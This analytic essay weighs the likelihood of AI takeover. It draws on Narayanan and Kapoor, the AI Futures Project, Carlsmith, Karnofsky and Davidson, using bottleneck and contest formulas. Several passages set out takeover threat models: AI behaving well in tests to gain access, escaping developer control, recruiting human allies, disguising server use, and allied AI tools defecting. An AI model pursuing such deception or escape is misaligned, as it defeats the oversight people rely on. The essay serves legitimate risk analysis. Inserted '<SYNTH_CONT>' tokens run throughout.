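Narayanan, in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three limits to human abilities and gives an example of each. Human chess players are limited by computation. They would do better if they could examine more positions before they move, and a computer can examine vastly more.

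Writing has an intrinsic limit, which comes from the task itself. Narayanan's slides don't explain the example, but presumably more computation can't make a letter ten times better once it is clear and well judged. Medical research has a knowledge limit. Even a faster thinker has to wait for a new drug to be tested in people to find out whether it works in them.

Extra computing power gives a machine a large lead only when computation is what limits performance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when people need superhuman speed outside games, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and leave humans in control of the whole system.

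They think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that humans are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They specify self-interest because many tests of persuasion ask very little of the participants, who only have to give a £20 bonus to charity or say whether they believe a claim.

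Some arithmetic shows how a forecaster could be close to the limit. The Brier score, a common measure of error in forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability of an event is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and someone who said 60 per cent would score 0.22. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01, and even a superintelligence could not remove the other 0.21.

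However, what counts as irreducible depends on the available information. If a better poll justified a probability of 95 per cent, the best expected score would fall to about 0.05. A machine could then gain a large lead by collecting better information, even if it could not reason any better from the old polls.

Medical research also lacks information. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that people can't transform the world without understanding it, and can't understand what they can't measure. A physicist in 1500 could not have worked out that Jupiter has moons, however hard he thought, because he had no telescope.

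Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars to show how slow and dangerous it can be to gather such information. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved them through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. In other industries, much of what an AI would need to know is unwritten knowledge inside organisations, and it might have to learn this separately in each one. New knowledge about people often requires experiments on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably should not let such experiments expand rapidly for the sake of AI development.

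### Predicting a pinball

Some predictions fail even for someone who knows all the rules. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks, and nobody can predict which way the ball will go next.

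A player who knew the ball's position to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces. Knowing it to the nearest atom would be ten million times as precise, but the player could still predict only about 12. This extreme sensitivity to small differences is called chaos. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, although their statistics are often predictable. Another AI Impacts page applies this to the contest between humans and machines. Humans would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below the best possible performance at many important skills, but chaos can be used to prove that the best possible performance is low for some predictions.

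*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind prove too much. If chaos is common and plans require prediction, they would also show that humans can't be much better than mice at getting what they want. Humans succeed partly by avoiding the need to predict. They can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but they can build a roof. Casinos make money from roulette without knowing where the ball will land. Even in pinball, Heninger notes, professional players score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's motion.

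Chaos therefore rules out some plans for everyone, such as one that depends on calm seas on a particular day next year. It doesn't show that humans are nearly as good as possible at making plans that don't depend on such predictions, or at changing a plan when something unexpected happens.

### The returns to more intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about these limits more generally in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when the other things a task requires stay the same. He compares this with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

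*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors. Experiments take time, and some problems need data that nobody has yet. Some systems are so complex that more thought helps only a little. People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their approval. Finally, no agent can break the laws of physics.

A simple formula shows how such bottlenecks work. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data:

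$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{I} + \dfrac{0.5}{K}}$$

where

- $Y$ is how much an agent gets done in a year;
- $I$ is its intelligence;
- $K$ is everything else it needs, such as equipment, data, money, staff and permission.

All three start at 1. If $I$ rises to 10 while $K$ stays at 1, the bottom of the fraction falls from 1 to 0.55 and $Y$ rises to 1.82, so a tenfold gain in intelligence less than doubles the output. As $I$ rises without limit, $0.5/I$ shrinks towards zero but $0.5/K$ stays at 0.5, so $Y$ can never exceed 2.

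The ceiling moves when $K$ does, because it is always $2K$.

| Everything else ($K$) | Output if $I$ = 1 | Output if $I$ = 10 | Output if $I$ = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.62 | 5.83 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.2 | 100 | 200 |

The table also shows that more intelligent agents gain more from additional resources. If $K$ rises from 1 to 10, an agent with an intelligence of 1 produces 0.82 more, while one with an intelligence of 10 produces 8.2 more. A machine short of laboratories and money would therefore have good reason to get them, and its owner would have good reason to supply them.

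The formula assumes that intelligence can replace only some of the other things. Other assumptions give very different results for the same machine, with $I$ at 10 and $K$ at 1. If every task needed the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, output would stay at 1. If output were the square root of $IK$, it would be 3.16 and would have no ceiling as $I$ grew. If intelligence could replace everything else completely, output would be the average of the two, 5.5.

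How far intelligence can be turned into power probably varies from task to task and over time. A good chemist needs fewer experiments than a poor one, and a simulation can replace some wind tunnel tests. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, and intelligence to get around more and more of them over time, except for absolute limits such as physical laws. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks have no way around them. That is a fair objection to calling a bottleneck permanent, but a way around it may still take many years to find, and predicting that a machine will find it quickly also requires evidence.

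### Disagreements about intelligence

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which self-improving AI transforms the world within a few years. Some of the paper's arguments concern $I$, or how far a machine could surpass humans in ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. They argue that intelligence is ill-defined, especially between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a half-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is ill-defined too, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Yet a jumbo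 jet is plainly larger than a person. This answers the complaint about measurement well, but it leaves open how much power a plainly more intelligent machine would have.

The group also questions whether the limits on performance lie near the human level. The best person in a city usually outperforms the best in a village, and better methods raise the record further. In forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who outperformed the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's predictions. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed close to the limit.

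Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that they never thought biology set the limit. Better data and training can reduce the irreducible error, and humans can use AI to improve their own forecasts. They claim that forecasting does not benefit from huge amounts of computation as chess does, so expert teams with fairly simple tools can get nearly all the available accuracy. The history of forecasting fits this quite well, since the improvements came from selecting people, combining their judgements and giving them better tools. But the prediction becomes very hard to refute if the human side may use any AI system, however good. It is much clearer if humans may use only simple tools.

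That version can be tested. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and projected that they would match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching individual superforecasters would not refute a prediction about outperforming trained teams, but it would greatly weaken the claim that humans are near the limit. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. People lose little by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test whether GPT-4 can persuade them to act against their own interests. The paper also points to suicides linked to chatbots. These involve the gravest harm to the person, but individual cases can't show whether a machine is more persuasive than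 a human would be.

The critique's best evidence that human limits can be far below the real ones is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It reports that humans had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and that AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. The computational limit in chess describes this problem poorly, because biologists were not held back only by slow thinking. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. In the formula, $K$ was already large, but $Y$ stayed low because people had too little ability to use $K$. The case suggests that a more capable machine could make sudden progress wherever people have collected more information than they can understand. It is much weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has yet collected the information.

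It is not always obvious which kind of problem a case involves. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow progress of self-driving cars on the need for safe practice on real roads, which is part of $K$. The AI Futures Project blames the machines' poor data efficiency, pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. Data efficiency is close to what Chollet calls intelligence, so on this account the obstacle was a lack of $I$. A teenager has also spent some 16 years watching objects move and people behave, so 20 hours understates her experience, but she still did not need to drive millions of miles. More efficient learners would probably need less practice, so part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the outside world came from the machines.

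### Disagreements about acquiring everything else

Even if everyone agreed on how intelligent machines will become, they would still disagree about how quickly a machine, or its owner, could increase $K$.

*AI is not normal technology* asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. This is Yudkowsky's point about guns, and it is partly right, but output today becomes equipment tomorrow only at a certain rate. Suppose that an agent turns a fraction $s$ of its yearly output into more $K$. According to the formula, the number of years it needs to increase $K$ from 1 to 10 is

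$$T = \frac{1}{2s}\left(\ln 10 + \frac{9}{I}\right)$$

| Intelligence ($I$) | Years if it reinvests a tenth of its output | Years if it reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 11.5 | 1.2 |

A tenfold rise in intelligence cuts the time here by more than two-thirds. After that, even unlimited intelligence cuts the remaining time by less than a third, while reinvesting ten times as much cuts it by nine-tenths. These numbers are again only illustrative, but two people could agree about a machine's intelligence and disagree tenfold about how soon it would become powerful.

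An agent can also use what other people already have, if they let it, instead of building everything itself. This can be slow, as it was with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

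The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that the important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, with little regulation and no factory to rebuild. This reply is strong for research done on computers but weaker for industry, where the group acknowledges more barriers, though it does not think they are insurmountable.

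The two sides disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys presumably asked about different uses or reached different doctors. Neither measures how often doctors let the AI decide, which would be a better measure of its power.

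When permission is slow to arrive, a sufficiently capable system might speed it up. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of how stubborn such obstacles are. It still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The difficulty is mostly in getting institutions to change. A better design would not remove that difficulty, but a machine that was exceptionally good at politics might, which is one reason the dispute about persuasion matters.

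Such a machine could also pay people. Patel observed that physicists do not run the world, and *AI is not normal technology* answers that powerful people hire physicists and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control and then obtains money, computers and human helpers. The story can make each step easier to imagine, but it can't show how likely the steps are or how long they would take, and Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree on both points.

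Self-improvement is another point where $I$ and $K$ diverge. The AI Futures Project treats it as the central issue because the group expects self-improving machines to become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if machines achieve such self-improvement.

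Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on people to keep some of these limits in place. They expect organisations to give a system access to important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be given that access. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but doubts that they would work against a far more capable AI. It compares such an AI to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password protects most people from ordinary criminals, but someone Mossad wants to spy on needs much stronger protection.

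A system that wanted more power could also behave well in early tests to gain access. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that defenders have advantages, including their own AI tools and the ability to examine the system's internals. If they are right, owners can keep withholding access from systems that would misuse it. But owners may grant access to such a system if it is much better at deceiving its examiners than they are at detecting deception.

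## Relative advantage: over whom, at what and by how much

An AI system's chance of fooling its examiners depends on their skill as well as its own. One sceptical view of AI takeover extends this to everything else an AI might do to gain control of the world. On this view, its chances depend mostly on how capable it is compared with other agents, human and artificial, and very little on its absolute capability. If a thousand equally powerful systems are ready to stop one rogue, making them all more powerful, including the rogue, doesn't help it. The view therefore implies that ability becoming concentrated is more worrying than ability rising everywhere.

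Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks that whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers", which is roughly the difference between being extraordinarily good at something and being able to overpower others with it. A system could be superb at hacking and still achieve little if equally good systems had already fixed the world's software. Some obstacles, however, don't come from opponents, such as the billions of dollars it takes to build a modern chip factory.

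### One person, the best groups, or everybody

Carlsmith counts an AI system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. This is a low baseline, since the system doesn't have to be superhuman at everything. He admits that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers, and he doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

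Because the threshold is low, the defeat of humanity doesn't follow by definition when AI systems reach it. He therefore adds a separate premise that attempts by AI systems to gain power will grow until they permanently disempower nearly everyone. He points out that an AI could far outperform the best individual workers and still not outperform the best human organisations with the best available technology. For example, an AI might write better programs than any engineer and still produce less than a large company's engineering department.

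*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, proposes that people watch for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years while adjusting the plan. An agent could be strategically superhuman and still be very bad at solving a Rubik's cube with its own robotic hands, because it could pay or persuade someone else to solve it.

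A reader objected that a small agent on a laptop would hardly threaten humanity. The reply was that strategic action depends on an agent's situation, so such an agent would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable groups. That answers the objection, but it means that an agent needs power as well as techne to count. An agent that already outmanoeuvres the best human groups from its actual position has much of the power that the post is meant to warn about. Asking what an agent could do if someone gave it the resources would provide a more useful warning.

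Beating the best group is also much easier than beating everyone combined. The best-run company in the world could not defeat its competitors, its customers and several governments at the same time. Bostrom's list of "superpowers" uses the higher standard. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, explains that an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The superpowers are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. One might call such a lead relative super-capability. Some writers similarly reserve the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine that could outthink humanity as a whole.

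This standard may be higher than a takeover requires, since humanity has never acted as a single party. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico had far more local allies than soldiers of their own. Suppose that the techne of all humanity adds up to 100, but governments can agree to use only 10 of it against an AI in time. An AI with 15 would then have the advantage. The most relevant baseline is therefore the part of humanity that would actually oppose the AI, which depends on politics as well as technology.

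### A lead in some abilities

An AI might be far ahead in one ability and behind in another, and a lead is worth more in some abilities than in others. Hacking is a contest with whoever defends the computers, so, as Carlsmith notes, an AI's absolute skill matters less than how it fares against the defences of its own time. A program that could have broken into almost any bank's network in 1995 might fail today. Hiding from investigators is a similar contest. Technological research is less of a contest, because experiments take time even when nobody is competing or resisting. The two kinds of task can also interfere with each other. For example, a secret weapons programme needs laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide.

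Sceptics sometimes argue that no single AI will lead in enough abilities at once to take over the world, which might require being among the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, research, management and the control of physical systems. If one person in 1,000 were outstanding at each of these seven abilities and the abilities were unrelated, only one person in $10^{21}$ would be outstanding at all seven. Human talents are somewhat correlated, so the real proportion must be higher, but even the most able people specialise. Perhaps the best AI hacker and the best AI negotiator will likewise be different systems.

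The argument works better for contests among AI systems than for contests between them and humans. A new general-purpose model often improves on the previous one at nearly everything, so one model could outperform the best humans in all seven fields while a specialised model still beat it in each. The Rubik's cube example shows that an AI also doesn't need every skill itself, and it may be able to buy the skills it lacks.

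### Two formulas for a contest

To say how large a lead would be enough, one needs some rule for turning a lead into a chance of winning. Economists who study conflicts such as wars and lawsuits use formulas called contest success functions. Let $A$ be the strength of the AI, $H$ the strength of the humans who oppose it, and $p$ the probability that the AI wins. The first common formula depends on the ratio of the two strengths:

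$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + H^m}$$

The number $m$ expresses how decisive superior strength is. If $m$ is 1, strength works like lottery tickets, and a side with twice as many tickets is twice as likely to win. If $m$ is large, the stronger side almost always wins. The second formula depends on the difference between the strengths:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{H-A}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Nobody has measured these strengths for humans and AI, so the following numbers only show how the formulas behave.

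| AI against humans | Ratio, $m$ = 1 | Ratio, $m$ = 3 | Ratio, $m$ = 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 20 against 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 10 against 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 10 against 8 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first two rows show why it isn't enough to say that danger depends on relative ability. Suppose a new technology makes both sides ten times as strong. Nothing changes in the ratio formula, because the factor of ten cancels out. In the difference formula, the AI goes from a moderate favourite to a near-certain winner. Someone who believes only relative ability matters could therefore regard general technological progress as harmless if they mean the ratio, or as extremely dangerous if they mean the difference.

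The formulas are more closely related than they look. The ratio formula can also be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m(\ln H - \ln A)}}$$

which is the difference formula applied to the logarithms of the strengths. Chess ratings already work like this. A lead of 400 Elo points makes a player's expected score ten times the opponent's, whether the two are rated 800 and 400 or 2,800 and 2,400. Two people might thus disagree about whether an AI's lead has grown only because one of them counts ability in points and the other in multiples. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent on some test doesn't settle it, because nobody knows how much strength a percentage point represents.

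Even a side with no advantage sometimes wins. With $m$ at 3, an AI a quarter as strong as its opponents has a 1.5 per cent chance of winning. If 50 such systems each tried once, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 54 per cent. The chances would probably not be independent, since people learn from failed attempts. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans, which would make the next attempt harder. He is less confident that these measures would be enough, because more capable systems would be better at avoiding attempts that are likely to fail. The incidents could then stop before anyone had solved the underlying problem.

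### Humans with AI tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that to take over, a rogue AI would have to be more powerful than future humans, who would use AI too and have far better tools than people have today. People who imagine a war between humans and machines often overlook this and picture the humans with only today's equipment. Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, expect AI to surpass current human performance in many fields, including software engineering and hacking.

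They divide AI systems by the time horizon of their goals. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term system pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be sure the strategy is good until someone has carried it out. Only a long-term system could try to take over the world, so the relevant contest is between long-term AI and humans with short-term AI. They illustrate this contest with two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

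Barak and Edelman doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. Thinking harder helps an engineer a great deal, but they believe it helps a strategist less because the distant future is unpredictable. They cite the Swedish conscription tests as evidence. Doctors outscored the chief executives of large firms on these tests but earned only a third as much.

Like the example of the powerless physicists, this evidence covers only the narrow range of human intelligence. The argument also relies on a clearer division between short-term and long-term work than exists. One reader of the essay pointed out that scientists have long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Companies that want AI to do such work will have a reason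 to build systems that plan far ahead.

Still, the general point about tools makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose an AI has a strength of 10 and unaided humans have 1. With $m$ at 3, the AI's chance of winning is 0.999. If AI tools raise the human side to 8, its chance falls to 0.66. Barak and Edelman conclude that the AI would not have an insurmountable advantage, and 0.66 is consistent with that, but it also means that humanity would probably lose. Even at equal strength, the AI has a one in two chance of winning. To cut that to 1 per cent, the human side would need to be about 4.6 times as strong as the AI. That may be achievable, since humans start with the armies, the power stations and the chip factories, but it requires much more than matching the AI's strength.

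The humans in the first firm may also contribute less and less. Barak and Edelman think a company's board would not blindly trust an AI whose strategy could be justified only by a vast tree of possible moves, like some queen sacrifices in chess. But if such advice kept working, rival firms would be under pressure to follow it without understanding it. A company or an army could end up like the chess teams whose human partners had become useless. The contest would then be between two AI systems, one of which was supposed to be working for people.

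If tools count as part of human ability, the best human groups become harder to beat as people become more capable by using AI. In the discussion under *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a reader complained that this made the baseline a moving goalpost, which AI might never pass even if it became arbitrarily powerful. The post's author was happy for it to move, since human strategic ability has always changed, for example when crowdfunding made new kinds of cooperation possible. The reader then suggested that keeping the baseline ahead of AI would be an obvious way to avoid the danger.

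The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not place much hope in it, because AI systems could use most of the same improvements. If people invent a better way to raise money, an AI can use it too. The exceptions are improvements to humans themselves, such as devices that connect brains to computers. A shared tool helps the weaker side if it brings everyone up to a similar level, but may not if it amplifies existing ability. If a tool multiplies both strengths by ten, the AI's chance of winning stays the same in the ratio contest formula and rises in the difference formula. If it adds 10 to both strengths, so that 2 against 1 becomes 12 against 11, the AI's chance stays the same in the difference formula but falls from 0.89 to 0.56 in the ratio formula with $m$ at 3.

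The humans' AI tools might also stop working or change sides. Suppose that 7 of the humans' strength of 8 in the earlier example comes from AI. If those systems stopped working, the contest would again be 10 against 1. A system that joined the other side would shift the gap by twice its strength, because the humans would lose what the AI gained. If all of them did so, the contest would be 17 against 1. If half did, it would be 13.5 against 4.5, and the AI's chance of winning would be 0.96.

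Whether this would happen depends on how similar the systems are and what they are trying to achieve. Copies of one model could share a fault, so using some copies to guard against others gives a company less protection than it would expect from the number of guards. Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that a system with only short-term goals would have no reason to join a rebellion. They acknowledge that training for short-term goals could accidentally produce long-term ones, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a system the right long-term goals.

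### Victory by numbers

An AI need not be more intelligent than people to have an advantage over them. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through their numbers. He imagines a system that can do more or less anything a remote worker can do on a computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the computers that trained it to run a great many copies.

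The calculation divides the computing needed for training by the computing that one copy uses in a year. Suppose training takes $10^{30}$ operations and one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so each copy uses about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations a year, and the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, which uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

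A later estimate has fewer copies but also includes their speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though he notes that they might often have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

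Several hundred million workers would still be a small minority of the world's workforce, so the first batch of copies isn't enough to support Karnofsky's conclusion. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there are billions of them. He compares the situation to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

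Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the number of copies of an AI is not a measure of what the copies can do together. Their work may overlap, and one weakness may affect them all. If the techne of a group grew only with the square root of its size, 300 million copies would have about 17,000 times the techne of one. Such a group would still be formidable, but more like a very large company than a rival civilisation.

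The argument also depends on whether the copies work for or against humans. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep designing systems that coordinate with one another against humanity, and he leaves the reasons for another occasion. If most of the copies did what their owners wanted, their numbers would strengthen the human side. Karnofsky thinks that having many developers with their own systems wouldn't help if all those systems cooperated, because what would matter then is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

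He also answers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He says AI systems could recruit human allies, who would rent property and computers in their own names, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. These steps are conceivable, but the AI systems would have to evade people who may be looking for exactly this. A few hundred million copies would also need a lot of hardware, and whoever pays for the electricity could notice.

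### Losing ground without a fight

Humans could also lose their position without a contest. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. No single AI would have to dominate the others, either. He observes that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human government rules the world.

This could happen while everyone gets richer. Suppose that AI-run businesses produce 1 per cent of the world's output and grow by 30 per cent a year, while human-run businesses produce the rest and grow by 2 per cent. The AI-run businesses would produce half of all output after 19 years and 99 per cent after 38. Nobody would have attacked the human-run businesses, and their own output would have more than doubled, but people would directly run only 1 per cent of the economy.

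Whether people would lose power depends on who controls the other 99 per cent. If the AI-run businesses have human owners who can change their instructions, power has moved to them. But if the owners can no longer understand or replace the systems, they may keep the legal titles and the profits without much control. The calculation shows only that competition can produce an enormous relative advantage without hostility or secrecy, not which of these outcomes would follow.

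Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. Each replacement could make sense to whoever made it, because the AI was cheaper or better. A company that kept its workers might lose business to one that replaced them, and a country that refused to make such replacements might fall behind its neighbours.

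Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can keep the authority to switch off a system but lose the practical ability to do so. If a hospital has relied on AI for ten years to schedule operations and order medicines, its staff may all have forgotten how to do this themselves. The hospital could keep a backup and have its staff practise using it, but that costs money every year and brings no obvious benefit until something goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think delegation by itself amounts to disempowerment. The loss becomes permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it.

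Voting rights and property law might last long after human labour has lost its economic value. Retired people in many countries have considerable political influence although they no longer work. But they live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day, so it isn't clear how well the comparison fits a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

### Leads between rival developers

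If other AI systems are to restrain a rogue one, they must not be too far behind it. The same goes for a company or government that might use a leading system to seize power. People usually describe the gap between two developers in months, but the advantage that a given number of months provides depends on how fast AI is improving. If a measure of ability doubles every $d$ months, a rival that is $L$ months behind trails by a factor of

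$$2^{L/d}$$

An intelligence explosion can turn an ordinary commercial lead into a huge relative advantage, even if the rival never falls further behind in time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, a rival three months behind has half the leader's effective compute. If an explosion shortened the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lag would leave the rival with an eighth. Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, and a ten-day lead would then mean having about 1,000 times the rival's effective compute.

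Who gets that advantage depends on what drives the intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories. They expect AI to automate these in that order, which gives three possible explosions, each adding a loop to the one before.

| | Software only | Software and chip design | All three loops |
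|---|---|---|---|
| **Main delay** | About three months to train a new model | Many months to produce new chips | Years to build new factories |
| **Chance that progress accelerates** | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
| **Possible growth in effective compute** | $10^{12}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| **Who controls it** | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | The same, with influence for chip suppliers | These and much of heavy industry |
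| **Likely countries** | United States | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Many, including China and the Gulf states |
| **Concentration of power** | Potentially extreme | Lower | Lowest |

Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough, and their estimated chances of acceleration leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The reasoning about control is simpler. A company that already owns enough chips needs nobody's help to improve its software, so a software explosion could leave one company far ahead of everyone else. Davidson and colleagues warn that its leaders might use AI to carry out a coup. An explosion that needs new factories also needs mines, power stations and construction firms in many countries, and the owners of any of these could bargain or refuse.

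A leader's advantage may not last. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion slows down after increasing effective compute about a thousandfold. That is ten doublings, or ten months at one doubling a month. A rival that started three months later and progressed at the same rate would have an eighth of the leader's effective compute from the third month to the tenth, and would catch up by the thirteenth. Much would depend on whether the leader could use those seven months of maximum advantage to stop the rival, perhaps by buying up the available chips.

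Spreading AI widely among developers doesn't necessarily protect humans, because a balance among rival systems helps people only if some of those systems are on their side. Carlsmith thinks humanity would be in a weak position, even with no single system ahead, if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways nobody intended and controlled most economic and scientific growth.

### Capability and control

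Humans don't restrain AI only by being stronger than it. They also test it, limit its access and stop it when something goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore compare what AI can do with society's capacity to control it. They write the capability-control gap at time $t$ as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the capabilities of AI systems that could have serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens.

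The formula is less exact than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so they treat the gap as shorthand. Subtraction makes sense only if the two quantities have the same units. Otherwise, the choice of units can determine whether the gap seems to grow or shrink. Suppose that an index of AI capability rises from 10 to 20 while an index of control rises from 30 to 38. The gap goes from −20 to −18, so control's lead seems to shrink. If control is instead counted in units half as large, the same improvement takes it from 60 to 76. The gap then goes from −50 to −56, so control's lead seems to grow.

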